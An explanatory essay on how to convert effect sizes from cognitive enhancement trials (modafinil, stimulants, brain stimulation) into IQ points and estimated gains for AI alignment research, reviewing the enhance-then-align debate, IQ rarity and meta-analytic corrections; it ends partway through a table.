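# Converting cognitive enhancement effect sizes into gains for AI alignment research

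## The question and the units it needs

Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation, sleep, training or genetic methods to raise the mental performance of healthy people. Interest in it comes mostly from universities and competitive workplaces, where people want to learn faster or concentrate for longer. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want it to produce researchers clever enough to work out how to make such systems safe. Trials of enhancement methods do not measure that ability. In a typical trial, psychologists give one group a drug and another a placebo, set both groups a memory or attention test, and report the difference between their scores in standard deviations, a unit of spread. The question is how much more AI alignment research would follow if a treatment improved scores by, for example, a fifth of a standard deviation.

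*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a common definition of AI alignment, the process of ensuring that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend. Most current work addresses only behaviour, because scientists cannot yet say whether today's systems have coherent goals. The enhance-then-align strategy is to raise human intelligence first, so that enhanced researchers can solve the alignment of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the problem has a solution, but that present researchers are nowhere near it and, like the alchemists, cannot reliably tell a working idea from one that only feels as if it works. In their view, handing the problem to an AI fails because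 an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Humans, they argue, at least start with human motives, and people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein might learn to catch their own errors. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect such people to outpace AI development. The plan needs many of them, years or decades of work, and a halt to frontier AI development before it starts.

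An effect size cannot settle whether this strategy would work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment once systems operate in open-ended conditions. If that is right, smarter researchers would have no solution to find. People also disagree about whether smarter people would lower or raise the risk of extinction from AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and is known online as tsvibt, writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that he expects them to lower it. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the reasons to expect the opposite, including that smarter people would also speed up research on building AI. This matters for the conversion because a gain in research output helps the strategy only to the extent that it goes to alignment.

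### Effect size and standard deviation

*Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions* (Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues, 2012), a guide for the US Department of Education, begins with a school superintendent who learns that a vocabulary programme raised the average reading score from 703 to 718. The superintendent can't tell whether 15 points is a lot, because that depends on how widely pupils' scores vary. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation (SD). When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average.

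The effect size (d) is the difference between treated and untreated scores divided by an SD:

d = (treated mean − untreated mean) / SD

A 10-point gain on a test with an SD of 40 gives d = 10/40 = 0.25, as in an example from Lipsey and colleagues. Many papers call this quantity a standardized mean difference (SMD) or report it as Hedges' g, which adds a correction for small samples. The choice of SD matters more than the name. The same 10-point gain in a group with an SD of 20 would give d = 0.5, even though that group gained no more points.

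An effect of d = 0.2 means that the average treated person scores 0.2 SDs above the average untreated person. If scores are normally distributed, this puts the average treated person at about the 58th percentile of the untreated group, up from the 50th. The two groups still overlap almost completely, and a randomly chosen treated person outscores a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment does nothing. The change in percentile also depends on where a person starts. In Lipsey and colleagues' table, a gain of 0.2 SDs moves someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th, but from the 95th only to the 97th. Working scientists presumably start closer to the 95th.

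Researchers often call an effect size of 0.2 "small", 0.5 "medium" and 0.8 "large", following the statistician Jacob Cohen. Lipsey and colleagues warn against using these labels. Cohen based them on his general impression of effects across all social and behavioural research, and he cautioned against using them as a general standard. Treatments that cut heart attacks by about half have effect sizes below 0.2. On school achievement tests, where few programmes reach 0.3, an effect of 0.25 is large. A "small" effect on test scores could therefore matter a great deal for alignment research if research output were very sensitive to it. Whether output is that sensitive is an empirical question.

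### The IQ scale

IQ provides a common scale for trials of different treatments. To build an IQ test, a publisher first gives it to a large sample of people at each age. *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient*, a textbook chapter, describes this step as computing the average score at each age level. The publisher then sets that average to 100 and one standard deviation (SD) to 15 points, so an IQ of 115 is one SD above the mean. An effect size of 0.2 on an IQ test is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points.

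IQ expresses rank in a population. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people of the same age, but this doesn't mean they have 30% more intelligence than someone with an IQ of 100. Raw scores rose through most of the twentieth century in many countries (the Flynn effect), but publishers reset the average to 100 each time they updated the norms. Similarly, if a pill made everyone on Earth better at reasoning by the same amount, the average IQ on freshly normed tests would still be 100.

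Equal steps in IQ need not be equal steps in ability. The way the scale is constructed doesn't determine whether the step from 145 to 160 involves more or less reasoning power than the step from 100 to 115, or whether it adds more or less to a person's research. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that no general measure of performance holds across all possible minds. IQ compares people with each other, so it can't tell us what score is needed to solve a problem such as alignment.

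The normal curve gives a rarity for each score. The last column below applies those rarities to a population of 8 billion.

| SDs above the mean | IQ | Rarity of that score or higher | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

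The bottom row is there because tsvibt, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets the goal of having many people 7 SDs above the mean, a rarity he rounds to 1 in 10^12.

Nobody has measured the lower part of this table. On a forum about gifted children, a poster who signs as Ul.H. pointed out that a score of 160 should occur about once in 31,560 people, while the samples behind the tests contain only a few thousand. In the sample of 2,200 children for the WISC-IV, a widely used children's test, one child reached 151 on one of the composite scores and none reached 150 on the full scale. A sample of that size should contain an average of 0.07 children at 160 or above. The publisher nevertheless issued extended norms for composite scores up to 210 by extrapolating beyond the highest scores observed.

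Tests also have a ceiling, the maximum score, which everyone who answers all the questions correctly gets, however much their abilities differ. Warne (2012) recounts how the psychologist Lewis Terman worked around a ceiling in the 1920s. Terman gave gifted children of about ten a school achievement test meant for eighth-graders, because gifted eighth-graders would have clustered near its maximum. This method doesn't work for adults, because there is no higher grade whose test they could take.

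Psychologists' counts of very high IQ scores do not fit the normal curve. The Gifted Development Center in Denver calculated that Colorado, with about 575,000 schoolchildren, should have fewer than six who score above 168. Over ten years, its staff found more than 115, including 23 above 180, using an old version of the Stanford-Binet test. Very bright children are more likely than others to be tested at such a centre, and new pupils enter the schools over ten years, but neither fact comes close to explaining a twentyfold excess. Either the population has more people at the extreme than the normal curve predicts, or the old test exaggerated high scores. Either way, any figure for the rarity of IQs above about 160 is extrapolated from a model. "IQ 205" is useful in calculations as shorthand for 7 SDs above the mean, but no living person has earned that score on a test that could validly measure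 it.

### General ability, loading and reliability

Most enhancement trials use short tasks, such as remembering a changing list or suppressing a habitual response, instead of full IQ tests. Converting their results to the IQ scale therefore requires two more quantities.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. General ability, written g, is the common factor behind this pattern, and a test's general-ability loading is its correlation with that factor. On a task with a loading of 0.6, people who are 1 SD above average in general ability score, on average, 0.6 SDs above the mean. General ability accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the task's scores, and the other 64% comes from skills specific to the task and from chance. A drug can therefore raise scores without raising general ability, for example by keeping people alert through a dull half-hour. *FAQ why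 not develop weak human intelligence amplification* makes this criticism of most of the modest methods people propose, arguing that they improve alertness or focus or reduce the need for sleep, but probably don't change how complex an idea someone can grasp. It adds that people can train for IQ tests, so even a higher IQ score may not mean higher general ability.

Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that is not measurement error. With a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is noise. On a scale with an SD of 15, that noise has an SD of 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7 points, enough to change one person's score noticeably from one day to another. In a large trial the errors roughly cancel and barely affect the average gain, but they widen the spread of scores and so reduce d. A true gain of 3 points gives d = 3/15 = 0.20. Without the noise, the SD would be about 13.4 and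 d would be 0.22.

Reliable tests can still give the same person different scores. One pupil in a norming study scored 125, 110 and 105 on three respected children's IQ tests. A 20-point gap is much larger than the gains most enhancement trials report, so those gains show up only in group averages.

IQ also leaves out some of the talents that alignment research might need. *HIA and X-risk part 2* counts philosophical ability, judgement, creativity and taste as parts of intelligence, but uses IQ because it is fairly easy to measure, while acknowledging that it misses much. Determination and conscientiousness fall outside even that broad definition, though they probably affect the output of long research projects.

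### The steps of the conversion

The running example is modafinil, a drug that doctors prescribe for narcolepsy and that some healthy people take in the hope of thinking better. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of the drug in rested adults and found an overall effect of d = 0.12. That would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Converting this effect into a gain for alignment research takes five steps.

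1. Choose an effect size. Studies of one treatment can produce many, for different tests, doses and groups of people. For modafinil the starting value is 0.12.
2. Convert it to IQ points. Multiplying by 15 gives 1.8 points, on the assumption that the trial tasks behave like an IQ test and that the whole gain is a gain in general ability. Loading, reliability and the spread of scores in the trial all call for corrections.
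3. Convert IQ points to research output, meaning what a researcher produces, whether the available studies count papers, citations, patents or solved problems. This step needs evidence from outside the enhancement trials.
4. Scale up to the field. The total depends on how many researchers use the treatment, for how much of their working time, and on how many of them work on alignment.
5. Compare the result with the target, which is whatever the enhance-then-align strategy requires.

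Steps 2 to 4 amount to a multiplication:

gain in field output = 15 × d × k × b × u

Here k is the share of the test gain that reflects general ability, b is the percentage change in output per IQ point, and u is the share of the field's work that the treatment reaches. With invented values of k = 0.5, b = 1% and u = 0.5, modafinil's 1.8 points become 0.9 points of general ability, which raises output by 0.9% for each researcher who takes it and by 0.45% for the field. Errors in these values also multiply. If k, b and u could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 3.6%, without counting any uncertainty in d.

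The fifth step is harder to reduce to a multiplication. A 0.45% gain in the field's output means the same people working slightly better, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can solve problems that nobody now alive can solve. If enough ordinary research eventually adds up to a solution, the percentage is the right figure to compare with the target. If researchers below a certain level of ability make no decisive progress however long they work, the right measure is how far the treatment moves the most able individuals. Modafinil's 0.12 SDs would be about one-sixtieth of the distance from the mean to 7 SDs above it.

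## How much enhancement the strategy requires

Measuring modafinil against 7 SDs assumes that 7 SDs is the right target. Advocates of the enhance-then-align strategy set different targets, and some give no number.

### The stated targets

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein, but they don't say how big a step is. They name the mathematician John von Neumann as another starting point and give no IQ for either man. Wei Dai, who has argued about AI strategy online since 2004, once defined "von Neumann level" as an IQ of 180 or more, according to a commenter who quotes him under his post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). An IQ of 180 is 5.3 SDs above the mean, and on a normal curve about 1 person in 21 million scores that high. If Yudkowsky and Soares start from 180 and a step is one SD, they want people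 at 195 to 210. If they start from Einstein at 160 and a step is 5 points, the target is only 165 to 170. But on a normal curve at least 12,000 living people would already be at that level, which fits badly with their view that the problem may be too hard for today's top scientists, so the higher range is probably closer to what they mean.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page from If Anyone Builds It, describes this as a modest improvement. It would be modest for someone already at Einstein's level, but an average person would need to gain about 100 points.

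tsvibt sets his target of 7 SDs, or 105 points above the mean, by asking what the problem demands. He thinks it involves philosophical questions that nobody now alive could answer in the few decades available. Seven is roughly the first whole number of SDs beyond the present population. He goes no higher because every further change to the process that creates humans adds risk. Measured against this target, he calls brain training and nootropics (drugs and supplements that people take to think better) "weaksauce". Good sleep gets the same verdict, on the grounds that it helps but doesn't make supergeniuses.

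His later writing uses smaller numbers. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes strong amplification as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points (2 or 3.3 SDs), enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), where he explains what he would recommend to a philanthropic fund, the goal is to let people become "geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose". He has little interest in projects whose best plausible result is a small gain, although he says a fair chance of a small but real gain "could definitely be worth it". He doesn't count longer wakefulness or higher scores on tests that don't generalize as real gains. Most of the trials that later sections convert measure those kinds of effects.

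### Gain, level and number

An enhancement target can specify how much each person improves (such as a gain of 50 points), what level they reach (such as 7 SDs), and how many people reach it. No advocate specifies all three.

| Source | Gain per person | Level reached | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | not given | about 195–210, if Einstein is at 180 and a step is 15 points | "a large number" |
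| tsvibt, 2024 | 105 points for an average person | 205 | "many" |
| *HIA and X-risk part 2* | 30 or 50 points | 130 or 150 for an average person | anyone who wants it |
| Wei Dai's older proposal | not given | 180 or more | not given |

The effect of a given IQ gain depends heavily on where a person starts. Thirty points take an average person from 100 to 130, a level that about 180 million people have already reached. The same gain takes a researcher from 145 to 175, a level that the normal curve predicts about 2,300 people worldwide would reach. The average person goes from 1 in 2 to 1 in 44, becoming 22 times rarer, while the researcher becomes about 4,700 times rarer. If alignment needs ideas that very few people can have, only the researcher's gain is likely to matter. Reaching 205 would take a total gain of 60 points for the researcher and 105 for the average person.

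A treatment may not work equally well from every starting point. Commenters on the 7-SD target argued about this without settling it. One guessed that a method that raises an average adult by 2 or 3 SDs might add only 0.2 or 0.3 SDs for someone already 6 SDs above the mean, because the easy improvements would be gone. Another expected it to work at most half as well at that level. Nobody has data on people that far above the mean.

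The number of people who reach a given level depends on the size of the gain and on how many people receive it. Suppose a million people, with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, each gain the same amount. If they gain 30 points, the expected number at 205 or above is 0.3. If they gain 50 points, it is about 120, and if they gain 105, it is half a million. The smaller figures in the later writing are therefore compatible with the 7-SD target, provided that a very large number of people take part or that the participants start far above average.

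Proportions are misleading this far from the mean. In the running example, if all 8 billion people took modafinil and each gained the full 1.8 points, the expected number at 205 or above would more than double, from about 0.01 to about 0.02.

These counts also assume that the whole world has the same average and spread of scores as the populations on which publishers normed the tests. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that the norms come from rich and healthy countries. If the worldwide average on those norms were 90, about 1 million people would score above 145 instead of 11 million. The reader also did not trust the available country estimates, partly because of selective testing, so the counts are good only for rough comparisons.

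The total number of IQ points gained across a population doesn't show how high any individual's IQ becomes. In the discussion of *New cause area* (2026), tsvibt's appeal for charitable funding of intelligence amplification, a commenter claimed that a charity that reduces lead exposure raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. tsvibt agreed that this would deserve high priority if true. But a gain of 105 million points could mean one extra point for each of 105 million children, or an increase from 100 to 205 for each of a million people. He wants the second outcome, which removing lead can't produce.

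### Is there a threshold?

The usual argument for such a high level is that the first attempt at alignment has to work. tsvibt contrasts this with most technologies, where developers can fail, study the failure and try again. He thinks that if the first AI that can overpower humanity has the wrong goals, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake. Researchers would therefore have to get the design right from theory. Yudkowsky and Soares offer Einstein as evidence that people can sometimes do this, because he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed the discrepancies it predicts.

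Einstein is a weaker example than he looks, because people remember him for being right, and his success doesn't show how often equally able people reason from slight evidence to a wrong theory. Einstein himself did so in 1913, when he and Marcel Grossmann published gravitational equations that he abandoned two years later. If he had been allowed only one attempt at general relativity, he might have used it on those equations.

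Having more people review a first attempt can also make it more reliable, even if their ability is no higher. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai compares alignment to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for widely used systems, invited everyone to find flaws, and learned years later that an assumption in the proof was wrong. He would be more comfortable with an alignment proposal if thousands of world-class researchers had examined it over years or decades, in institutions built to counter human bias. Whether more reviewers can substitute for higher ability depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If each of 100 reviewers independently has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, they all miss it only 0.6% of the time. If the flaw follows from an assumption that everyone in the field shares, adding reviewers doesn't help. More able people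 might question that assumption, which is the best argument for seeking higher ability instead of more researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on people's ability to judge their own ideas. They suggest that people somewhere above Einstein's level would still make mistakes but might no longer be systematically overconfident, as the alchemists were. This assumes that greater intelligence brings better calibration, and they cite no measurements showing that it does. tsvibt concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, though he expects this to get harder as they understand the consequences more concretely. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists humility, patience and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning among the traits that alignment needs and that correlate less with IQ than technical skill does. It adds that enhanced people might become overconfident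 simply because they are the cleverest people around. If calibration does not improve with IQ, a researcher with an IQ of 205 could produce wrong solutions that are harder for anyone else to refute.

The lack of progress on alignment so far doesn't show that the solution is beyond the ablest people alive, because few of them have tried. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic methods to help, tsvibt suggests that roughly 3,000 people work on AI safety. If they were a random sample of everyone with an IQ above 130, the highest IQ among them would be about 165. This model is crude, since the field presumably attracts some people with much higher IQs. Still, under a normal distribution, about eight people alive would have an IQ of 190 or above, and they may never have spent a week on the problem. The lack of progress is compatible with a threshold of 170 or 205, or with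 no threshold and too few years of work.

tsvibt himself does not claim that anything special happens at 7 SDs. When a commenter proposed a sharp change at about 6.3 SDs, above which people could teach themselves far better ways of thinking, he replied that he saw no reason for a transition there. In his view, anyone cleverer than all previous humans would have some thoughts for the first time, and this would be true wherever the previous maximum was.

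*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a better reason for aiming high, one that doesn't depend on a threshold. Research on making AI more powerful benefits from large numbers of fairly clever people, because they can run many experiments at once and combine the results. Alignment research has less work that can be done in parallel. It often advances by discovering that a whole class of solutions fails, and researchers who don't know those results waste time on ideas that cannot work. Extra people with an IQ of 130 might speed up the dangerous research more than the protective research, while extra people at 190 would do more for alignment. tsvibt lists this among arguments that he does not necessarily accept. If it is right, a small gain spread across all of AI research could be worse than none.

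### One person or many

The commenter who proposed the transition at 6.3 SDs also thought that one person at 7 SDs would probably be enough. That person might find some way to put civilization on a safer course, though not necessarily by building an aligned AI. He again cited Einstein, arguing that a Manhattan Project for general relativity would not have helped much because few physicists could follow the theory even after Einstein published it. He said this was an impression from very few cases, and his scale counted sanity and drive as well as what IQ tests measure.

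tsvibt gave several reasons for wanting many. One person has a single thread of attention and may not want to work on alignment, and he rejects coercion. The *FAQ* adds that nobody knows how to increase wisdom, sanity or persistence to order, so they have to turn up by chance among the people whose intelligence has increased. This requirement multiplies quickly. If a project needs 100 researchers at 205 who are also in the top tenth on each of three unrelated traits, it needs 100 × 10³ = 100,000 people at 205 to choose from. If only one in a hundred of those who qualify wants to work on alignment, it needs 10 million.

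So even if one researcher were enough, the world might need thousands of enhanced people to get that one. A lone researcher at 205 would also have no equal to check their work. Wei Dai once raised the same objection with Yudkowsky about a small team, asking who would catch the philosopher's mistakes if the team had only one philosopher.

### Whether intelligence is the bottleneck

Some critics think the target measures the wrong thing. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* points out that most of the world's existing geniuses do not work on alignment, and that geniuses have so far done more to advance unsafe AI. He expects more geniuses to speed up both kinds of research, so that the world reaches the same outcome sooner. He rejects the idea that people become more careful once they are clever enough to see the danger, because he sees little connection between cleverness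 and caution in the people he observes. He also does not expect thousands of supergeniuses to improve decisions at the top, since millions of people are already cleverer than many heads of government and company bosses but do not have their jobs.

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* reaches a similar view. He supposes his IQ is 145, which would leave millions of people above him, and notes that almost none of them are doing anything about extinction from AI. They might not have heard of the problem ten years ago, but he thinks their inaction now suggests that good strategic judgement depends surprisingly little on intelligence. Another critic, replying to *New cause area*, argues that the world lacks people to carry out ideas it already has. That would call for a higher average IQ, which a few people with IQs of 205 would hardly affect.

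These observations are mostly about what clever people choose to do. They don't show what such people could achieve if they chose to work on alignment. tsvibt answers that steering clever people towards useful work, or persuading the world to stop building dangerous AI, is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. This may be true, but it assumes that intelligence can solve such problems, which his critics deny.

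The halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares demand is a stronger reply. If governments stop the race, enhanced people can't speed it up, and the two kinds of research no longer advance together. Its weak point is enforcement. Officials can find a large data centre by its power use, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that theorists can work on new routes to powerful AI using ordinary computers and conversation. Such work depends heavily on difficult ideas, so enhanced researchers would be unusually good at it.

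### The values of enhanced people

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2025 that the strategy replaces one alignment problem with a harder one. He imagines companies or governments producing huge numbers of genetically enhanced people, possibly with IQs above 300, and society coming to depend on their decisions, as others fear it will depend on AI. Humans, he writes, are already known to want power, status and pleasure at others' expense, and clever sociopaths to hide their intentions. He asks what anyone would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be sociopaths with IQs of 300 who were plotting to take over. Engineers can read an AI's intermediate reasoning, restore an earlier version of it, edit it and copy the version that behaves best, but they can't do any of this with a person. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, and an experiment on how genes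 affect character would take about twenty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of worry on the If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that modestly enhanced humans would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI differs enormously from people even if it has been trained to sound like them. The researchers would only need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, and would not have to become superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group with this task might try to seize power, but they think the danger is manageable if its members start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

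The two sides assume different amounts of enhancement. An IQ of 300 is 13.3 SDs above the mean, nearly twice as far as 205, and the claim that enhanced people keep ordinary motives is much more believable at 205. Even at 205 it is an extrapolation, because nobody has met such a person. Millidge argues that AI systems can learn the values people care about most because these come more from culture and language than from biology. If so, an enhanced child who grows up in an ordinary family should learn them too, which unintentionally supports the other side. This doesn't answer his points that power corrupts people and that individuals vary, and variation becomes a bigger problem as the number of enhanced people grows. If one enhanced person in a hundred were dangerous, a project with a single researcher would probably be safe, but a population of 100,000 would include a thousand dangerous people.

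An alignment project could select the kindest enhanced adults, but it would have no say over what the others did with their abilities. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* says that humans have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that anyone who wants enhancement can have it, because restricting it to good people would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught. With genetic methods, parents would also choose enhancement before the child had any character to judge.

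## Choosing the effect size to convert

The same treatment can give very different starting numbers. Modafinil's overall effect of 0.12 comes to 1.8 IQ points, but Roberts and colleagues also found an effect of 0.28 on tests of memory updating, in which people keep revising a short list in their heads, and that would come to 4.2. Anyone who wants a treatment to look good can usually find a number larger than the fair one, so it helps to fix some rules before looking at the results:

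1. Use trials of healthy, rested adults.
2. Compare the treatment with a placebo, or with a control activity that participants find equally convincing.
3. Take the average across all the tests, not the best single result.
4. Correct for results that researchers never published.
5. Note how long the effect lasts.

The best effect sizes to convert come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many trials and give more weight to the precise ones. They usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

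### Healthy and rested adults

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current through the brain from electrodes on the scalp. It seems to help people with brain diseases a good deal. *The therapeutic efficacy of transcranial direct current stimulation in managing Alzheimer’s disease* pools 16 trials and finds an improvement in overall cognition of 0.66 (interval 0.38 to 0.95). For Parkinson's disease, *Effects of transcranial direct current stimulation on non-motor functions* finds an effect of 0.82 from 13 studies. Multiplied by 15, these would be gains of 10 and 12 IQ points. But *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pools 23 studies of healthy adults and finds an effect of only 0.19, or about 3 points.

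The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues measured only working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds) and everyone in their trials was also doing cognitive training. Still, there are good reasons not to expect healthy people to gain as much as the patients did. A treatment might partly restore abilities that a disease has taken away, but healthy people have no such loss to recover. The tests also differ, since many of the Parkinson's trials used short screening tests for dementia, on which most healthy adults score close to the maximum. Even among the patients, scores improved on one of these screening tests but not significantly on another.

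Including patients does not always inflate the effect size. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) covers 19 placebo-controlled trials, some of them in psychiatric patients, and the drug's effect did not differ significantly between patients and other participants. But nobody can know in advance whether including patients will inflate the effect size for a new treatment, so the rule is still worth following.

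Tired participants cause a similar problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles about people who had gone without sleep for less than two days. Their accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by only about 0.1 SDs, which could have been chance, but lapses of attention on simple tasks worsened by about 0.8 SDs. Someone who catches up on sleep would regain those 0.8 SDs, which looks like 12 IQ points, but a researcher who already sleeps well would gain nothing. If a fifth of alignment researchers were that short of sleep on a typical day, a full night's rest for all of them would raise the field's average by 0.16 SDs on the attention tasks and by 0.02 SDs on the reasoning tasks, which are presumably closer to research.

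The same reasoning applies to drugs that counter fatigue. According to *Sleep deprivation*, a review of the effects of sleep loss and its treatments, 400 mg of modafinil significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. If staying awake lowered performance by 0.6 SDs and the drug restored half of that, a trial would report an effect of 0.3 SDs, but a rested person would get none of it. The review adds that repeated doses may fail to prevent a decline during prolonged sleep loss and could make people overconfident about their abilities, which would be a serious drawback in alignment research.

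Regular coffee drinkers who abstain before a caffeine trial may be in withdrawal when it starts, so a dose of caffeine can improve their scores just by ending the withdrawal. A researcher who drinks coffee every morning already has that benefit. Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, checked whether caffeine withdrawal explained part of the effect of amphetamine and methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin). They found no significant difference between trials that banned caffeine on the day and trials that did not.

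Healthy, rested volunteers may still respond differently from alignment researchers. Ilieva and colleagues cite evidence that stimulants can impair people who perform especially well without them. People seem to perform best when the brain's dopamine system is moderately active, so a drug that raises this activity could help someone below the best level and harm someone already at it. Too few trials reported participants' baseline ability for Ilieva and colleagues to test this. If this explanation is right, the pooled effect overstates what the most able researchers would gain, and stimulants could make some of them perform worse.

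### The average across tests

Roberts and colleagues ran a separate meta-analysis for each of three drugs and sorted the tests into eight areas, including memory updating, switching between tasks, recall and sustained attention. The modafinil analysis included 64 effect sizes from 14 studies. The p-value of .01 for the overall effect implies a confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.21.

The larger effect on memory updating, 0.28, may be no more than the luckiest of several noisy estimates. Working back from its p-value of .03 gives a standard error of about 0.13, which means that an estimate of this kind typically misses the true value by about that much. Suppose that modafinil's true effect were 0.12 in all eight areas, and that all eight estimates had independent errors of this size. The largest of the eight would then come out at about 0.30 on average:

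0.12 + 1.42 × 0.13 ≈ 0.30

The 1.42 is the expected value, in standard errors, of the highest of eight random draws. So a best result of 0.28 is about what chance would produce if the drug helped memory updating no more than the other functions. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* supports this reading. It found an overall effect of 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.15), with no significant difference between attention, executive functioning, memory and processing speed, or between doses of 100 and 200 mg.

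The two modafinil meta-analyses therefore differ on memory updating but report nearly the same overall effect. Their agreement isn't quite independent confirmation, since both presumably include many of the same trials. In an earlier review with stricter criteria, *Cognition enhancement by modafinil*, Kelley, Webb and colleagues (2012) found only three trials good enough to inform military use and described the pooled effect in rested adults as relatively weak.

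There is better evidence that methylphenidate helps some abilities more than others. Roberts and colleagues found an overall effect of 0.21 from 24 studies, with larger effects on recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control (0.27), which is the ability to hold back a habitual response. The same calculation for this drug gives an expected best result of about 0.38 and an expected second-best of about 0.31. The results for recall and sustained attention both exceed these values, so the drug may really help those two abilities more than others.

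Even so, 0.43 is the wrong number to convert into IQ. It measures the effect on recall tests, and researchers can look up most of what they forget. Someone could use it to estimate the effect on a job that is mainly memorization, but the overall 0.21 is a better starting point for research, which draws on many abilities. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* reports a trial of a more practical task, and its result is another reason for caution.

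### Disagreements about stimulants

Roberts and colleagues found no effect of d-amphetamine across 10 studies. Ilieva and colleagues pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants in total, and found small benefits. They found no significant difference between the two drugs.

Their figures for inhibitory control make it unlikely that amphetamine does nothing. The overall effect was 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.30), and the two largest trials, with 207 and 93 participants, both tested amphetamine and found effects of 0.21 and 0.20. Ten studies can easily miss an effect that small, so Roberts and colleagues' result does not show that the true value is zero. But a drug could improve inhibitory control while leaving the average across all abilities close to zero. A range of 0 to 0.2 for amphetamine would cover both findings.

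The two papers also disagree about which drug improves memory, although their effects are almost the same size. Ilieva and colleagues' largest effect, 0.45, was on delayed memory, which they defined as remembering material from an hour to a week after learning it. Ten of the 11 delayed-memory studies tested amphetamine, for which Roberts and colleagues found no effect. Roberts and colleagues' effect of 0.43 on recall came from methylphenidate.

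The delayed-memory effect of 0.45, which converts to 7 IQ points, also depends heavily on one laboratory. It produced the six largest of the 11 effects, all in men who took a low dose. The low-dose studies averaged 0.64, compared with 0.20 for the high-dose studies. But the same laboratory ran every low-dose study, used only male participants and often tested memory after longer delays, so nobody can tell whether the dose or one of these other differences explains the gap.

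Ilieva and colleagues left tests of intelligence and creativity out of their meta-analysis because they were studying inhibitory control and memory. Converting their results into IQ therefore depends heavily on the correction for general ability.

### Results that nobody published

Small trials can exaggerate a treatment's effect even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a team gives a drug to 20 people and a placebo to 20 others. The difference between the groups must be at least about 0.64 SDs to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.12 and journals publish only significant benefits, every published effect from a trial of this size will be at least five times the true one. The threshold is lower when each person takes both the drug and the placebo, on different days, as in most stimulant trials, but with 20 people it is usually still well above 0.12. In Ilieva and colleagues'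 analysis of inhibitory control, 18 of the 24 trials had fewer than 30 participants.

Researchers look for missing results with a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its precision. Precise trials should cluster around the true value, and small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If the small trials with poor results are missing, the plot is lopsided. The trim-and-fill method removes the most extreme positive results until the plot is balanced, then finds the new centre. It then restores the removed results and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side of that centre. The average of the full set is the corrected effect.

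Besides the stimulant results, the table below includes an effect of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), which passes a rhythmic current through the brain instead of a steady one. *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance* (Hou, Mao and Zhang, 2025) pooled 21 studies that used theta rhythms (about 4 to 8 cycles per second).

| Treatment and outcome | Before correction | After correction | IQ points at 15 per SD |
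|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants, inhibitory control | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Stimulants, short-term memory | 0.20 | 0.12 | 3.0 → 1.8 |
| Stimulants, delayed memory | 0.45 | 0.26 | 6.8 → 3.9 |
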